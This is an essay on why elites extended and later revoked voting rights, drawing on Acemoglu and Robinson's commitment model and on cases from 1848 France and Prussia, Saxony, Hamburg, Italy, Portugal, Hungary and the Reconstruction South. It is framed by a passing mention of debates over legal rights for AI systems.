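# When voting rights are taken back: what disenfranchisement shows about legal rights as commitments, and about rights for AI systems

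## Why a vote might bind where a promise does not

The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote, and also the set of people who hold it. In most Western countries, only a small minority held this right in the early nineteenth century, and nearly all adults did by the middle of the twentieth. But disenfranchisement, which means taking the vote from people who held it, in law or in practice, also happened in Europe, the Americas and South Africa. In France, it happened only about two years after the vote was granted.

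Extending the vote cost those in power money, which makes it puzzling that they did it. The British Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, while governments introduced free schooling, pensions and unemployment insurance. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites had to extend the vote to head off revolution, because nobody would have believed a promise of future payments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed the paper among the work of that year's laureates in economics.

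A vote might bind where a promise does not if the right to vote keeps binding the people who granted it after their reason for granting it has passed. Disenfranchisement is the obvious test of that claim. A debate since 2024 about legal rights for AI systems, and whether anyone would trust those rights to last, depends on the same claim.

### Power that passes and power that lasts

In *Our Argument*, the second chapter of their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of political power. A group has de facto power when it can use force, money or organisation against everyone else if it does not get its way, whatever the law says. De jure power comes from legal rules. Their example of de jure power is Britain's Labour Party, which governed when they wrote because it had won an election, not because it had more guns.

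A majority without the vote has no de jure power, but it sometimes has a good deal of de facto power. A depression or a lost war can bring people into the streets and make soldiers unreliable. Such moments don't last, and they are rare because many things have to go right at once for a revolt to be a serious prospect.

This creates a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believed because it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. An elite facing a crowd can sincerely offer lower rents, higher wages or poor relief. But once the crowd has gone home, the elite still makes the law and no longer has any reason to keep its promise. The crowd can foresee this, so it has reason to doubt the offer.

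A vote might bind where a promise does not because it moves the decision to someone else. In 1839 the Chartist J. R. Stephens called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question", by which he meant that every working man should have a good coat, a roof and a dinner. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that workers who demand a dinner under threat secure only today's, whereas voters can award themselves one next year as well. They call the vote a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise believable by attaching a penalty to breaking it or making it impossible to break.

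### The model, step by step

Acemoglu and Robinson turn this reasoning into a game between a rich elite and a poor majority that continues for ever. Every period runs in the same order:

1. Both sides learn whether revolt is feasible. With probability *q* it is. Otherwise it would destroy so much that the poor never try it. The draw is fresh each time, so a threat this year makes one next year no more or less likely.
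2. The elite decide whether to extend the vote. If they keep it to themselves, they set the tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. Any revolt they attempt succeeds: the elite lose everything, and the poor take over the country's capital for good, less the part that the fighting destroys.
4. If there is no revolt and the elite have extended the vote, the median voter sets the tax. Since the poor are more than half the population, that voter is poor.

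The tax rate cannot reach 100% because people can move their capital into household production, which the state cannot tax. If a unit of capital yields *A* in the market and *B* at home, the highest workable rate is (*A* − *B*)/*A*, and poor voters choose that rate.

An elite in control sets the tax at zero in quiet periods. Under threat, they would like to pay just enough to keep the peace while holding on to the vote, since that is cheaper than paying full tax every year. Whether they can depends on *q*, how often threats come, because the poor expect to be paid only in periods of threat. Acemoglu and Robinson find a threshold, *q*\*, above which these payments are enough and the elite keep the vote. Below it, the poor would revolt against any such offer, and the elite can prevent this only by giving them the vote.

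These results come from Markov perfect equilibria, in which each side's choice depends on the present situation and not on what anyone did or said before. A promise by itself therefore has no effect on later choices. This assumption could bias the model against promises, so in an appendix Acemoglu and Robinson let the poor punish a broken promise. Promises then work over a wider range, but below a lower threshold the elite still have to give the poor the vote.

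Oddly, this implies that a majority able to pose a constant threat is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state under Bismarck, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the franchise. The example is imperfect because German men over 25 did have a vote after 1870. That legal right gave them limited power, however, since landlords controlled the vote in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore date German democracy from 1919.

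### An illustration in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose revolt is worth 50 to the poor, a transfer is worth 10 in each period in which they receive it, and the discount factor is 0.9, so that 10 next period counts as 9 now. A formula in Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, gives the value of a promise to pay only under threat, starting from a moment of threat. With transfer *T* and discount factor *δ* it is

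*T* × (1 − *δ*(1 − *q*)) / (1 − *δ*),

which with these figures comes to 10 + 90*q*. A permanent vote brings 10 in every period and is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100.

| What the elite offer | Worth to the poor | Better than a revolt worth 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment only under threat, *q* = 0.2 | 28 | No |
| Payment only under threat, *q* = 0.6 | 64 | Yes |
| Permanent vote | 100 | Yes |

The promise holds only if *q* is at least about 44%. Below that, the elite have to offer something whose benefits continue in quiet years.

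The original theorem was too simple about when the elite offer the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson published *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* in 2018. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, identifies the corrected result as Proposition 1, the one with the threshold. The example shows one difficulty. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat. A single payment of 10 now, with that expectation, is worth about 74 to them. They would accept it, so the elite gain by delaying the reform. But if the elite delay every time, the expectation is false and the offer is worth 28 again. Neither conceding at once nor always delaying is therefore a stable plan. The argument about promises depends on the comparison of 28 with 50, which still holds.

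Dower and colleagues also let the elite hand over part of its control, rather than all or none. The elite chooses the probability that the majority decides policy in a given period, and it picks the lowest one that prevents revolt. With the figures above, that probability is about 38% when *q* is 0.1, about 31% when *q* is 0.2, and zero when *q* is 0.6.

### Permanence as an assumption

The figure of 100 depends on nobody ever taking the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson write, "We assume that if voting rights are extended, they cannot be rescinded". In a footnote they grant that coups happen, but argue that shutting people out again is relatively costly once they have the vote and have formed parties.

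The 2000 paper assumes that the franchise is irreversible rather than deriving its permanence from the model. This assumption matters because the elite in the model have a strong motive to reverse the reform. In the first quiet period after it, the threat of revolution has gone, the poor are voting for the highest tax the economy will bear, and the elite would be better off under the old rules. The same motive made their earlier promise worthless, and only the rules of the model prevent them from cancelling the vote. A further problem is that elites in the model concede the vote where threats are rare, so the people who gain it are those least able to defend it later with the threats that won it.

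A vote can be quite insecure and still avert revolt, provided it delivers a good deal more than the poor need. Suppose the elite can revoke the vote with probability *r* each period, and the poor get nothing afterwards. The vote is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9(1 − *r*)). At a 5% risk it is worth 69, which is enough to avert revolt, but at 20% it is worth 36, which is too little. The threshold is a risk of one in nine, or about 11%, at which people expect the vote to last nine periods on average. If the elite gives the poor only the bare minimum, as in Dower and colleagues' version, there is no such margin, and the vote fails to avert revolt if there is any risk of revocation.

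The 11% figure also assumes that nothing follows revocation. If people who lose the vote can still revolt at the next threat, and threats come with a probability of 0.2, the vote averts revolt until the risk of revocation exceeds about 39% a period. Whether those people kept their organisations and any weapons they had therefore matters in explaining any reversal.

*Our Argument* gives fuller reasons for expecting votes to last. Parties and trade unions form around elections, and their members will fight to protect what they have built. The majority may also gain some control over the army. These developments are plausible but take time, so a vote should be most fragile in its first years. The same chapter names landowners as the elite most likely to turn against democracy, because voters can tax land more easily than other capital and because farming can use forced labour, which industry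 mostly cannot. The later models relax the assumption that the vote is permanent by including coups and elites who invest in keeping control.

In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) also treat democracy as permanent in their model, and they explain the value of voting rights by saying that they are hard to take back once granted. Their statistical evidence shows that European countries widened the franchise after revolutionary events in neighbouring states. This bears on why elites gave the vote, but not on whether they could take it back.

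A right might also last because the people who granted it no longer want it back. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, models an elite that can either seize what others produce or spend it on public goods such as roads. Each new holder of property rights takes a share of anything seized, while a road serves a large elite as well as a small one. Once enough people hold rights, the elite gains more from building than from seizing, even though nothing prevents it from seizing. Langtry too assumes that nobody can take a property right away, so the model does not show that such rights survive. It does suggest that a right needs less protection if granting it makes repeal unprofitable than if the grantor pays for it every year and resents it.

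### Three ways to undo a vote

Repeal in law changes the legal rule that gave the right. France brought in universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, and a law of 1850 then removed 2.8 million men from the electorate. Acemoglu and Robinson record this in the same paper in which they assume that such reversals do not happen. Repeal is public and can usually be dated. It is also what entrenchment is meant to stop. Entrenchment is legal protection that makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority.

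A right is blocked in practice when it remains in law but violence, fraud or administration stops people from using it. Argentina's 1853 constitution gave all men the vote, but corruption kept it from meaning much until the reforms of 1912. In that case the blocking began when the vote was granted, so it did not undo an earlier freedom. A two-thirds rule for amendments does not prevent blocking, because blocking requires no amendment.

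In a captured democracy, people vote and their votes are counted, but policy still follows the elite's interests. According to *Our Argument*, Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties rigged the electoral rules through the twentieth century so that no left-wing party could get in, and strongly redistributive programmes never reached the agenda.

In the worked example, repeal and blocking both end the stream of 10s, while capture shrinks it. A permanent vote that brings less than 5 a period is worth less than 50, so an elite that can cut the vote's benefits below that level can undo the bargain without disenfranchising anyone. Milder capture may instead help the vote last. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that General Pinochet's constitution in Chile, which gave too few seats to the cities, made the democracy that followed both less redistributive and more stable, because the elite had less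 reason to attack it. If that is right, some of the most durable voting rights have lasted because they changed little, so a long unbroken franchise is weak evidence of a binding commitment.

The kinds can run together. An electorate that violence has thinned out may choose the legislature that then rewrites the law.

### What to ask of each case

For any reversal, we need to know whether the elite conceded the vote under threat, whether the threat had passed when they withdrew it, and whether they withdrew it by repeal, blocking or capture. The strongest evidence against the theory is a case where an elite conceded the vote under threat, waited for the threat to pass, and then took the vote back, because people expect this of a promise and the vote was supposed to prevent it. A withdrawal in the middle of an armed struggle is weaker evidence, because it shows who was stronger at the time,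 which the vote was never supposed to decide.

It is hard to establish why rulers extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson support their account of Britain's 1832 reform by quoting the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the parliamentary record and found that they had joined remarks from two occasions and misdated one of them. More seriously, Osborne argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and not an uprising. This reading is persuasive, so the quotation should not carry much weight, though Grey also spoke in that passage of "violent disturbance", and the riots of the preceding years also support the case for a threat in 1832. By the count in *Democracy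 by Mistake* (2020), theories in which rulers deliberately chose to share power, whether from fear or for some other reason, may help explain at most about a third of the democratizations since 1800. In most of the others, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered, so the vote that resulted was not a commitment anyone had made.

Evidence from Russia supports only one of two predictions of the theory that seats work as a commitment. In 1864, after a lost war and a wave of peasant unrest, Tsar Alexander II set up elected local assemblies, the zemstvos, with a fixed number of seats for peasants in each district. Dower and colleagues found that peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often, as the theory predicts. They then looked at village schools, one of the main ways money reached the peasantry. If seats worked as a commitment, unrest should have done more for schooling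 in districts without an assembly, where peasants had only the threat of unrest to bargain with, but it did less. Dower and colleagues think it more likely that rebellious districts got fewer seats because officials feared giving rebels a share of state power. The allotment of seats stood until 1890, when the government cut the peasants' share.

Elites have not always extended the vote as a concession to the people who received it. According to the main rival to the threat theory, one faction of an elite extends the vote because it expects to gain from the new voters. Langtry traces this view to Lizzeri and Persico and to Llavador and Oxoby. Historians have attributed this motive to Benjamin Disraeli, whose Conservatives helped defeat a milder Liberal bill and then passed the British reform of 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the reform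 increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs, where they were weak, and by 45% in the counties, where they were strong. But where the motive was party advantage, the vote was never a pledge to the new voters, and a party that withdraws it after it stops being useful has not broken the kind of commitment the threat theory describes.

A vote imposed by an outside army is even further from the model. The local elite did not choose it and may never have accepted it, and it rests on the soldiers' de facto power while they stay. What happens after they leave is good evidence about the claim in Acemoglu and Robinson's footnote that parties and habits formed under a franchise make it hard to undo. It is much weaker evidence about whether a frightened elite can bind itself, because the local elite never tried to.

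## Europe, 1849 to 1922: electorates widened and then cut

In 1848, with crowds in the streets, new governments in France and Prussia gave the vote to millions of men. Little more than two years later, with order restored, both countries had cut it back. These reversals are the closest European match to a concession withdrawn once the threat has passed. Later cuts in Saxony, Hamburg, Italy, Portugal and Hungary had more varied causes.

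### France: three million voters removed

A Paris crowd overthrew King Louis-Philippe in February 1848. On 5 March the new provisional government gave the vote to every Frenchman aged 21 or over who had lived in his commune for six months. The electorate rose from about 246,000 to nearly 10 million, according to *Democratic Exclusion* (Bateman, 2013), a comparative history of the right to vote in the United States, Britain and France.

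The new voters did not immediately push for taxes on the rich. In June 1848 the army crushed a rising of Paris workers, and in May 1849 the electorate gave a majority to the conservative Party of Order. But when socialists began to win by-elections in 1850, the conservative majority decided to purge the electoral rolls.

The constitution of 1848 ruled out any tax qualification and fixed the voting age at 21, but it set no limit on residence requirements. The majority used that gap in its law of 31 May 1850, which required voters to have lived in the same canton for three years. Three years on the local tax roll automatically counted as proof, so tax status again helped determine who could vote. A son living at home could rely on a declaration from his parents, and a live-in servant on one from his employer. A worker who had changed jobs during the three years needed a separate declaration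 from every employer. If an employer refused, a justice of the peace could decide.

The law also took the vote from men convicted of vagrancy or of attacking "the principle of property and the family". A man could lose his vote for five years for breaking the law on political clubs or distributing pamphlets illegally.

According to the London weekly The Spectator, the interior minister, Baroche, argued that six months' residence left elections to a floating population with no stake in local affairs. The Spectator also pointed out that French town workers moved constantly in search of work, so a residence rule would mainly exclude republicans, as it did. Bateman counts 2,963,734 men removed, about 30% of the electorate and slightly more than in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Paris lost 56.6% of its electors, and the industrial city of Lille lost 80.3%.

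Engels reported from Paris that June, in *Letters From France VII*, that the law had passed without the slightest disturbance, and he described the workers as once again "without votes, without muskets". The loss of the muskets helps explain why nobody rose to defend the vote. Workers had won it by force of arms, but they had lost most of that de facto power in June 1848, two years before they lost the vote. Having a large electorate did not protect it. Twenty years earlier, King Charles X had tried to shrink an electorate of fewer than 100,000 wealthy taxpayers, and the attempt helped to provoke the revolution that removed him.

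France seems to count against the theory on the three questions set out earlier. Revolt had produced the vote, the threat had largely passed when the Assembly cut it, and the Assembly did so by legislation. But Louis-Philippe's government had refused reform and fallen, so the elite that cut the vote in 1850 had not made the promise itself. France therefore tests whether a grant binds later rulers, and only indirectly whether a frightened elite can bind itself. The conservatives also left the franchise alone for nearly two years after the June rising. Safety from revolt gave them the opportunity to cut it, but they acted because socialists had begun to win seats.

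### How French men got the vote back

The law lasted eighteen months. In November 1851 President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte asked the Assembly to restore universal male suffrage. He told the deputies that the exclusion had given agitators a grievance, and that a three-year residence rule was even worse for choosing a president than for choosing an assembly. They refused by 355 votes to 348. He seized power on 2 December and restored universal male suffrage himself.

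The excluded owed this reversal to Bonaparte, a would-be dictator who wanted popular support against the Assembly and who then made sure that their votes did him little harm. In the terms used here, he replaced a repeal with a captured democracy. According to Bateman, the government paid the campaign expenses of official candidates, suppressed some of their opponents and had the constituencies redrawn every five years to help its own side.

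Voters in the colonies did not recover even that. The republic of 1848 had abolished slavery there and given the colonies seats in the Assembly. Bonaparte's empire took the seats away, and Guadeloupe, Martinique and Réunion, where many of the new voters had been slaves, went without deputies until 1871.

French conservatives considered cutting the electorate again after the empire fell. In 1874 a parliamentary committee proposed a law that would have excluded about three million men, half of them by raising the voting age to 25. The Spectator objected that in a society devoted to equality nobody could safely withdraw universal suffrage once it had been granted, although France had done so 24 years earlier without a riot. Bateman notes that the deputies largely kept the wide national vote, even though influential men in every party disliked it.

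One explanation follows Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why voting rights become permanent. French men had been voting for a generation by 1874, but for only two years in 1850. The Spectator suggested a more tactical explanation, that the Bonapartists and the far left could have recruited the three million excluded men. A party that disenfranchises people lets any rival seek their support by promising to restore the vote, and Louis-Napoléon had already shown how effective that could be.

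### Prussia: everyone votes, but not equally

Prussia fits the model more closely than France does, because the same king granted the vote and then weakened it. Frederick William IV gave way to the Berlin crowds in March 1848 and accepted an assembly chosen by nearly all adult men. His troops retook control of Berlin that November. On 30 May 1849 he decreed the three-class franchise, which Prussia kept until the revolution of 1918.

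It worked as follows:

1. Officials ranked the voters in each district by the direct tax they paid.
2. The men at the top of the list who together paid a third of the total formed the first class. Those who paid the next third formed the second class, and everybody else went into the third.
3. Each class chose the same number of electors, and the electors chose the deputies. Voting was public, so landlords and employers could see how a man voted.

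In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters who together pay 30,000 thalers in tax, the 40 richest men pay the first 10,000 and form the first class. The next 160 pay the second 10,000 and form the second class, and the remaining 800 pay the rest and form the third. If each class chooses two electors, the first class has one for every 20 men and the third has one for every 400, so a rich man's vote weighs twenty times as much as a poor man's. These proportions are realistic, since the first class held under 5% of voters on average, and Deutschlandmuseum's *The rich are more equal than others* gives the same ratio of twenty to one.

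No man lost his vote under this decree, so it was not disenfranchisement in the ordinary sense. The change in law produced something close to capture, since most men could vote but the wealthy decided the result. On the other two questions, Prussia fits the worry exactly. The king conceded under threat and took back most of the concession once his army had the upper hand. For a Prussian worker in 1848, a grant of the vote turned out to be worth little more than a promise.

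The three-class system did not always give the king what he wanted. In the early 1860s liberals held a majority in the chamber and fought the crown over the army budget. Becker and Hornung, in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, examined every roll-call vote in the Prussian parliament from 1867 to 1903 and found that deputies from districts with more unequal voting power voted more liberally. A likely reason is that the system favored the biggest taxpayers, who in industrial districts were manufacturers and wanted different laws from landowners.

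Historians disagree about why it lasted so long. The usual account blames conservatives who refused any change, and deputies from districts dominated by large landowners did block several attempts at an equal vote. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that landowners are the elite with the most to fear from voters. *Reformkonservatismus im Kaiserreich?*, Rauschenberger's study of conservatives and electoral reform, describes a newer argument by the historian Hedwig Richter. She argues that conservatives defended the system without much passion and often admitted its faults, while the left's insistence on a fully equal vote made a compromise impossible. This may explain why partial reform failed, but it is less convincing about why the men who held the veto never offered something better.

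### Saxony: a franchise that widened by accident

The kingdom of Saxony, the third-largest state in the German Empire, gave workers the vote unintentionally rather than out of fear. In 1868 it replaced representation by social estate with a vote for men who paid at least three marks a year in tax, a rule meant to exclude most workers. Then a tax reform took effect in 1879, wages and prices rose, and skilled workers and miners qualified. "Here we've practically arrived at the universal suffrage," one regional governor complained that year. The number of eligible voters rose from 244,600 in 1869 to 536,000 in 1895, according to Retallack's *Mapping the Red Threat*, a study of electoral manipulation in Leipzig.

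The Social Democrats, the main workers' party, won their first seat in the Saxon parliament, the Landtag, in 1877. They had five by 1887 and 14 of 82 by the mid-1890s. Their opponents tried smaller restrictions first. In 1886 the Landtag raised the voting age for rural councils from 21 to 25 and doubled the residence requirement to two years. When Leipzig absorbed its working-class suburbs, the city's chief statistician, Ernst Hasse, worked out how each neighbourhood voted and packed socialist areas into one of five new constituencies. In the elections that followed in Leipzig, Social Democrats won about half the votes but only one of its five seats.

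In 1896 conservatives and liberals went further and gave the Landtag a three-class franchise on the Prussian model. Retallack reports that the Social Democrats won only one contest in the six partial elections between 1897 and 1907. Because a third of the seats came up for election every two years, the party's existing deputies left in stages, and by 1901 it had none. That October the Prussian envoy in Dresden called the chamber "the most conservative of all German parliaments" (Retallack 1990, *What Is to Be Done?*). Between 1903 and 1907 Leipzig's Social Democrats won 51.4% of the votes but none of the city's five seats.

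The same men could still vote in elections to the national parliament, the Reichstag. These elections had used universal and equal male suffrage since 1867, and Saxony's politicians could not change that. In 1903 the Social Democrats, who could elect nobody to the Landtag, won 22 of Saxony's 23 Reichstag seats.

This second franchise probably did more than anything else to keep the excluded organised. It gave the party a reason to campaign and a public count of its supporters. Party membership and the trade unions kept growing. In France after 1850, men removed from the rolls had no comparable election where they could show their strength.

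### Marches, a liberal split and the reform of 1909

Even with a party organising them, workers did not resist at once. *Putting Radicalism to the Test* (Nonn 1996) quotes a party organiser lamenting that Saxon workers would not "sacrifice an hour's wages" for Landtag elections, and the party blamed popular indifference for its failure to stop the law of 1896. But on 19 November 1905, after indoor meetings across the kingdom, between 20,000 and 30,000 people marched through the centre of Leipzig. In December, demonstrations in Dresden ended in clashes with the police. Nonn finds that most of the marchers were not militant, though many were ready to defy a police ban.

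The dates make it hard to credit the marches with the reform that followed. The Saxon government proposed a plan in the winter of 1903 to 1904, after the Reichstag result and well before the marches. Its next proposal came in July 1907, when there was less street protest and the Social Democrats had just done badly in a national election. The coalition behind the 1896 law had meanwhile broken up. In 1905 the liberals ended their ten-year electoral pact with the conservatives, partly over economic policy and partly over whether reform or repression was the better answer to socialism. According to Nonn, they even considered repealing the three-class vote.

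The National Liberals wanted more Landtag seats for the cities, because the constituencies heavily favoured the countryside, where conservatives were strong. An electoral law aimed at socialists had left the liberals as junior partners in a conservative chamber.

Under Saxony's law of May 1909, men aged 25 or over who paid direct state tax and met the residence rules could vote (*Saxon Electoral Law of 5 May 1909*, in the online supplement to Retallack's *Red Saxony*). The law awarded up to three extra ballots for income, property, education or age. Officials and party leaders expected more than half of Saxon voters to support the Social Democrats. Retallack writes that they repeatedly adjusted the thresholds in the hope of holding the party to 15 of the 91 seats.

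They miscalculated. Many more workers than expected qualified for a second or third ballot by income or by having turned 50, and new taxes and high prices brought in protest votes from shopkeepers and craftsmen. The Social Democrats won 25 seats, according to Red Saxony's *Landtag Deputies Elected, by Constituency, Saxony, 1909*. The conservatives' share of the chamber fell from more than half to less than a third.

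The extra ballots still achieved much of what their designers intended. In one Leipzig run-off, the Social Democrat won 54.2% of the voters but only 38.5% of the ballots, and lost. Retallack regards the 1909 law as a step backward from the rules in force before 1896. He is right about equality between voters, but the Social Democrats won more seats in 1909 than they ever had under the older law. Saxony is best described as a case of a cut that its authors partly undid after 13 years. An equal vote came only with the revolution of 1918.

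Saxony had not conceded the vote under threat, so the Landtag did not have to wait for a threat to pass. It reduced the value of the vote by changing the law. Workers lost something valuable in 1896, but nobody had pledged it to them, so the case offers little evidence about whether such a pledge would have held.

### Hamburg, Italy, Portugal and Hungary

Hamburg followed Saxony's example in 1906. The city-state's electorate had grown as more workers earned enough to qualify, and Social Democrats had begun to win seats. On 17 January police charged a demonstration against the proposed law outside the town hall. Later that day groups looted shops and fought the police across barricades. Nonn compares these events with those in Dresden. The parliament passed the law anyway. It removed no one from the rolls but divided the city's voters by income, so that those with more than 2,500 marks a year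 chose 48 deputies and those with less chose 24.

Italy cut its electorate by administrative means. A reform of 1882 had more than tripled it by giving the vote to men who had some schooling or paid a modest tax. In 1893 and 1894 peasants and workers in Sicily rebelled, and the government of Francesco Crispi put the island under martial law. It then ordered a review of the electoral rolls that required stricter proof of literacy. The number of voters fell from about 2.9 million in 1892 to about 2.1 million in 1895. A statute authorised the review, but it was closer to blocking the vote in practice than to repealing it, because the basic qualifications remained in force. The rolls did not regain their earlier size until about 1909. A law of 1912 then extended the vote to almost all men, including those who could not read.

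Italy widened the vote before the Sicilian revolt and narrowed it after soldiers had suppressed the revolt. The unrest helped persuade a government to restrict the vote, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model unrest comes first and leads governments to extend it.

In Portugal, radicals cut the electorate. Republicans overthrew the monarchy in 1910, and their first electoral law gave the vote to people who could read and to heads of households who could not. In 1913 they restricted the vote to literate men, and the electorate fell from about 850,000 to about 400,000. They did this because they believed illiterate peasants would vote as priests and monarchist landowners told them to, not because they feared redistribution. Sidónio Pais, an army officer who took power in a coup in December 1917, gave the vote to all adult men the following year. After his assassination, the republicans restored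 the literacy rule.

Hungary's wide franchise of 1920 owed much to foreign pressure. After the defeat of 1918 and two revolutions, the victorious Allies pressed for an elected government with which they could sign a peace treaty, and the 1920 election was held with broad suffrage and a secret ballot. In 1922, when the treaty was in force and the outside pressure had ended, Prime Minister István Bethlen narrowed the franchise by decree. New rules on residence and schooling reduced the electorate from about 40% of the population to a little under 30%. The decree also brought back open voting in most of the countryside, where labourers had to name their candidate in front of the authorities.

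### Why some cuts lasted

| Cut | Vote first conceded under threat? | Method | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1849 | Yes | Votes weighted by tax | Revolution, 1918 |
| France, 1850 | Yes, by a revolutionary government | Residence rule | Coup, 1851 |
| Italy, 1894 | No | Purge of the rolls | Slow recovery, then the law of 1912 |
| Saxony, 1896 | No | Votes weighted by tax | Partial reform, 1909; revolution, 1918 |
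| Hamburg, 1906 | No | Seats divided by income | Revolution, 1918 |
| Portugal, 1913 | No, granted by the winners of a revolution | Literacy rule | Coup, 1917, but only briefly |
| Hungary, 1922 | Partly, under foreign pressure | Residence and schooling rules, open voting | Wide suffrage with a secret ballot, 1945 |

Whether excluded people stayed organised does not by itself explain this pattern. German Social Democrats were the best-organised excluded group in Europe, yet they faced the three-class vote in Prussia and the income rule in Hamburg until the empire collapsed. French workers in 1851 had lost their clubs and weapons, but they recovered the vote faster than anyone else in the table.

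A split among those in power fits the early reversals better. In France the president turned against the Assembly, in Saxony the liberals turned against the conservatives, and in Portugal Pais broke with the republicans who had written the literacy rule. In each case one side expected to gain from voters whom the other had excluded or whose votes it had given less weight. In Prussia, conservatives and landowners held enough seats to keep such a split from mattering.

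Organisation still matters, because it affects what the excluded are worth to a possible ally and what they can demand in return. Saxony's liberals could see from the Reichstag results that the three-class vote had not weakened socialism. French voters in 1851 were numerous but had no such organisation, and they got back a vote that Bonaparte's officials could manage. Bethlen seems to have understood this. In a pact of December 1921, he allowed the Hungarian Social Democrats to operate legally in return for their agreement not to organise farm labourers. A few months later, he brought back open voting in the districts where those labourers lived.

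Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly since war and revolution ended several of the cuts for reasons that had little to do with voting rights.

Party advantage, the rival explanation, explains much of what happened here without assuming that elites were frightened or broke a commitment. Portugal's republicans removed poor voters because they expected them to support the right. In Leipzig, business and property-owning groups proposed local voting rules that would have hurt their own allies as well as the socialists. Bonaparte wanted the votes of the men the Assembly had excluded.

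The two explanations are hard to separate for the other cuts, because the party that rulers wanted to beat was also the party of the poor. The French law of 1850 hit the industrial north and the region around Lyon, where the left had done well. But it also hit poor farming districts in the west, where the royalist Legitimists drew support from labourers. A purely partisan law would have spared those voters, and many Legitimists outside the Assembly opposed this one. In Saxony, official statisticians under the three-class system sorted votes into two columns, Social Democratic and everything else, which suggests that in those years class divisions mattered more to the government than differences among its own parties. Rivalry among those parties became decisive later, when the liberals wanted to change the law.

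## The American South, 1867 to 1889: Black men keep the legal vote and lose its use

Most of the European governments that shrank their electorates did so by changing the law. White Democrats in the American South had less freedom to do that, because the federal Constitution has barred states since 1870 from denying a man the vote on account of his race. But over the twenty years after 1870, armed gangs, dishonest vote counts and partisan election officials made the vote less and less useful to the Black men who held it.

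### A vote imposed by Congress

The Civil War freed more than four million enslaved people. President Andrew Johnson planned to bring the defeated Confederate states back into the Union with much the same men in charge. Republicans in Congress, who had swept the elections of 1866, passed the first Reconstruction Act over his veto in March 1867. The Act put ten states under military command and required each to write a constitution giving Black men the vote before it could regain its seats in Congress. Army officers organised voter registration.

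About a million formerly enslaved men gained the right to vote, according to World Policy Conference's *Political and socioeconomic effects of Reconstruction in the American South*. The history website Brewminate reports that 735,000 Black men and 635,000 white men registered in the ten states. Black voters outnumbered white ones partly because Congress had barred many former Confederates from voting. The Equal Justice Initiative, a civil rights organisation, counts 258 Black men among the 1,027 delegates who wrote the new constitutions, and they made up a majority of the delegates in South Carolina. According to History News Network's *How the Black Vote Became a Monolith*, more than 300 Black legislators held state or federal office in the South by 1872.

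The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, extended the ban on excluding voters by race to the whole country and gave Congress power to enforce it. Repealing it would have taken two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so it was about as hard to repeal as an American law can be. Congress then passed the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871, which made it a federal crime to keep men from voting by force or threats and allowed the president to send troops against the Ku Klux Klan, a white terrorist group. These Acts were ordinary laws that a simple majority in Congress could repeal.

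The victorious North imposed this vote on the planters who had run the South before the war. The planters did not grant it themselves to calm a dangerous crowd. *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, an article on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, quotes James Garfield, then a congressman and later president, as wanting civil governments in the rebel states with "a cordon of bayonets behind them". The planters therefore broke no promise of their own when they attacked the vote, and Black voters had to judge whether the North would keep its promise to go on enforcing their right.

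Northern Republicans had reasons to make that promise. Their party could not win in most of the South without Black votes, and the writer W. E. B. Du Bois later argued that only Black suffrage could have made the South accept the results of the war. But these reasons could weaken, and enforcement required money and political effort every year.

### What the soldiers made possible

The army that occupied the South was small from the start and soon shrank. It had about 40,000 men there when the war ended and 11,000 by the end of 1869, according to *Was freedom road a dead end?* by Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2026). The number of army posts then fell from roughly 200 in 1871 to 70 in 1876. Some counties therefore had soldiers nearby and others had none, so researchers can compare them to estimate what the soldiers achieved.

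Chacón and Jensen (2019), in *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation*, compared taxes in occupied and unoccupied counties. Where many residents were Black, occupied counties levied higher taxes than similar counties without troops, and their taxes fell more after the troops left. Occupied counties also elected more Black politicians and had fewer political murders. Black men had the same legal right to vote in both kinds of county, so this is good evidence that the right produced results only where someone with de facto power enforced it.

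One objection is that the army may have sent troops to places that already differed. Frieden and his colleagues found larger garrisons in counties with larger Black populations. In a later study with Sidak Yntiso, Chacón and Jensen partly addressed this by studying the closure of posts. Most posts closed because Congress had shrunk the whole force, as Broadstreet explains, so the closures depended less on local politics than the original placements did. The three researchers still found that nearby troops made the election of Black legislators more likely.

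Frieden and colleagues studied what Black families gained, using data on troops and on the offices of the Freedmen's Bureau. The Bureau was a federal agency that founded schools and helped former slaves with contracts and legal claims until Congress stopped funding it in 1872. In the average county, about 21% of Black children aged 6 to 16 were at school in 1880. A Bureau office and a strong Republican vote were each associated with attendance about 2.4 percentage points higher. An average of 6.3% of Black men did skilled or professional work, and the share was 2.8 points higher where there had been an office. In 1900 and 1910, after most Black men had lost the vote, Black residents of these counties were still more likely to own farms and homes than those elsewhere.

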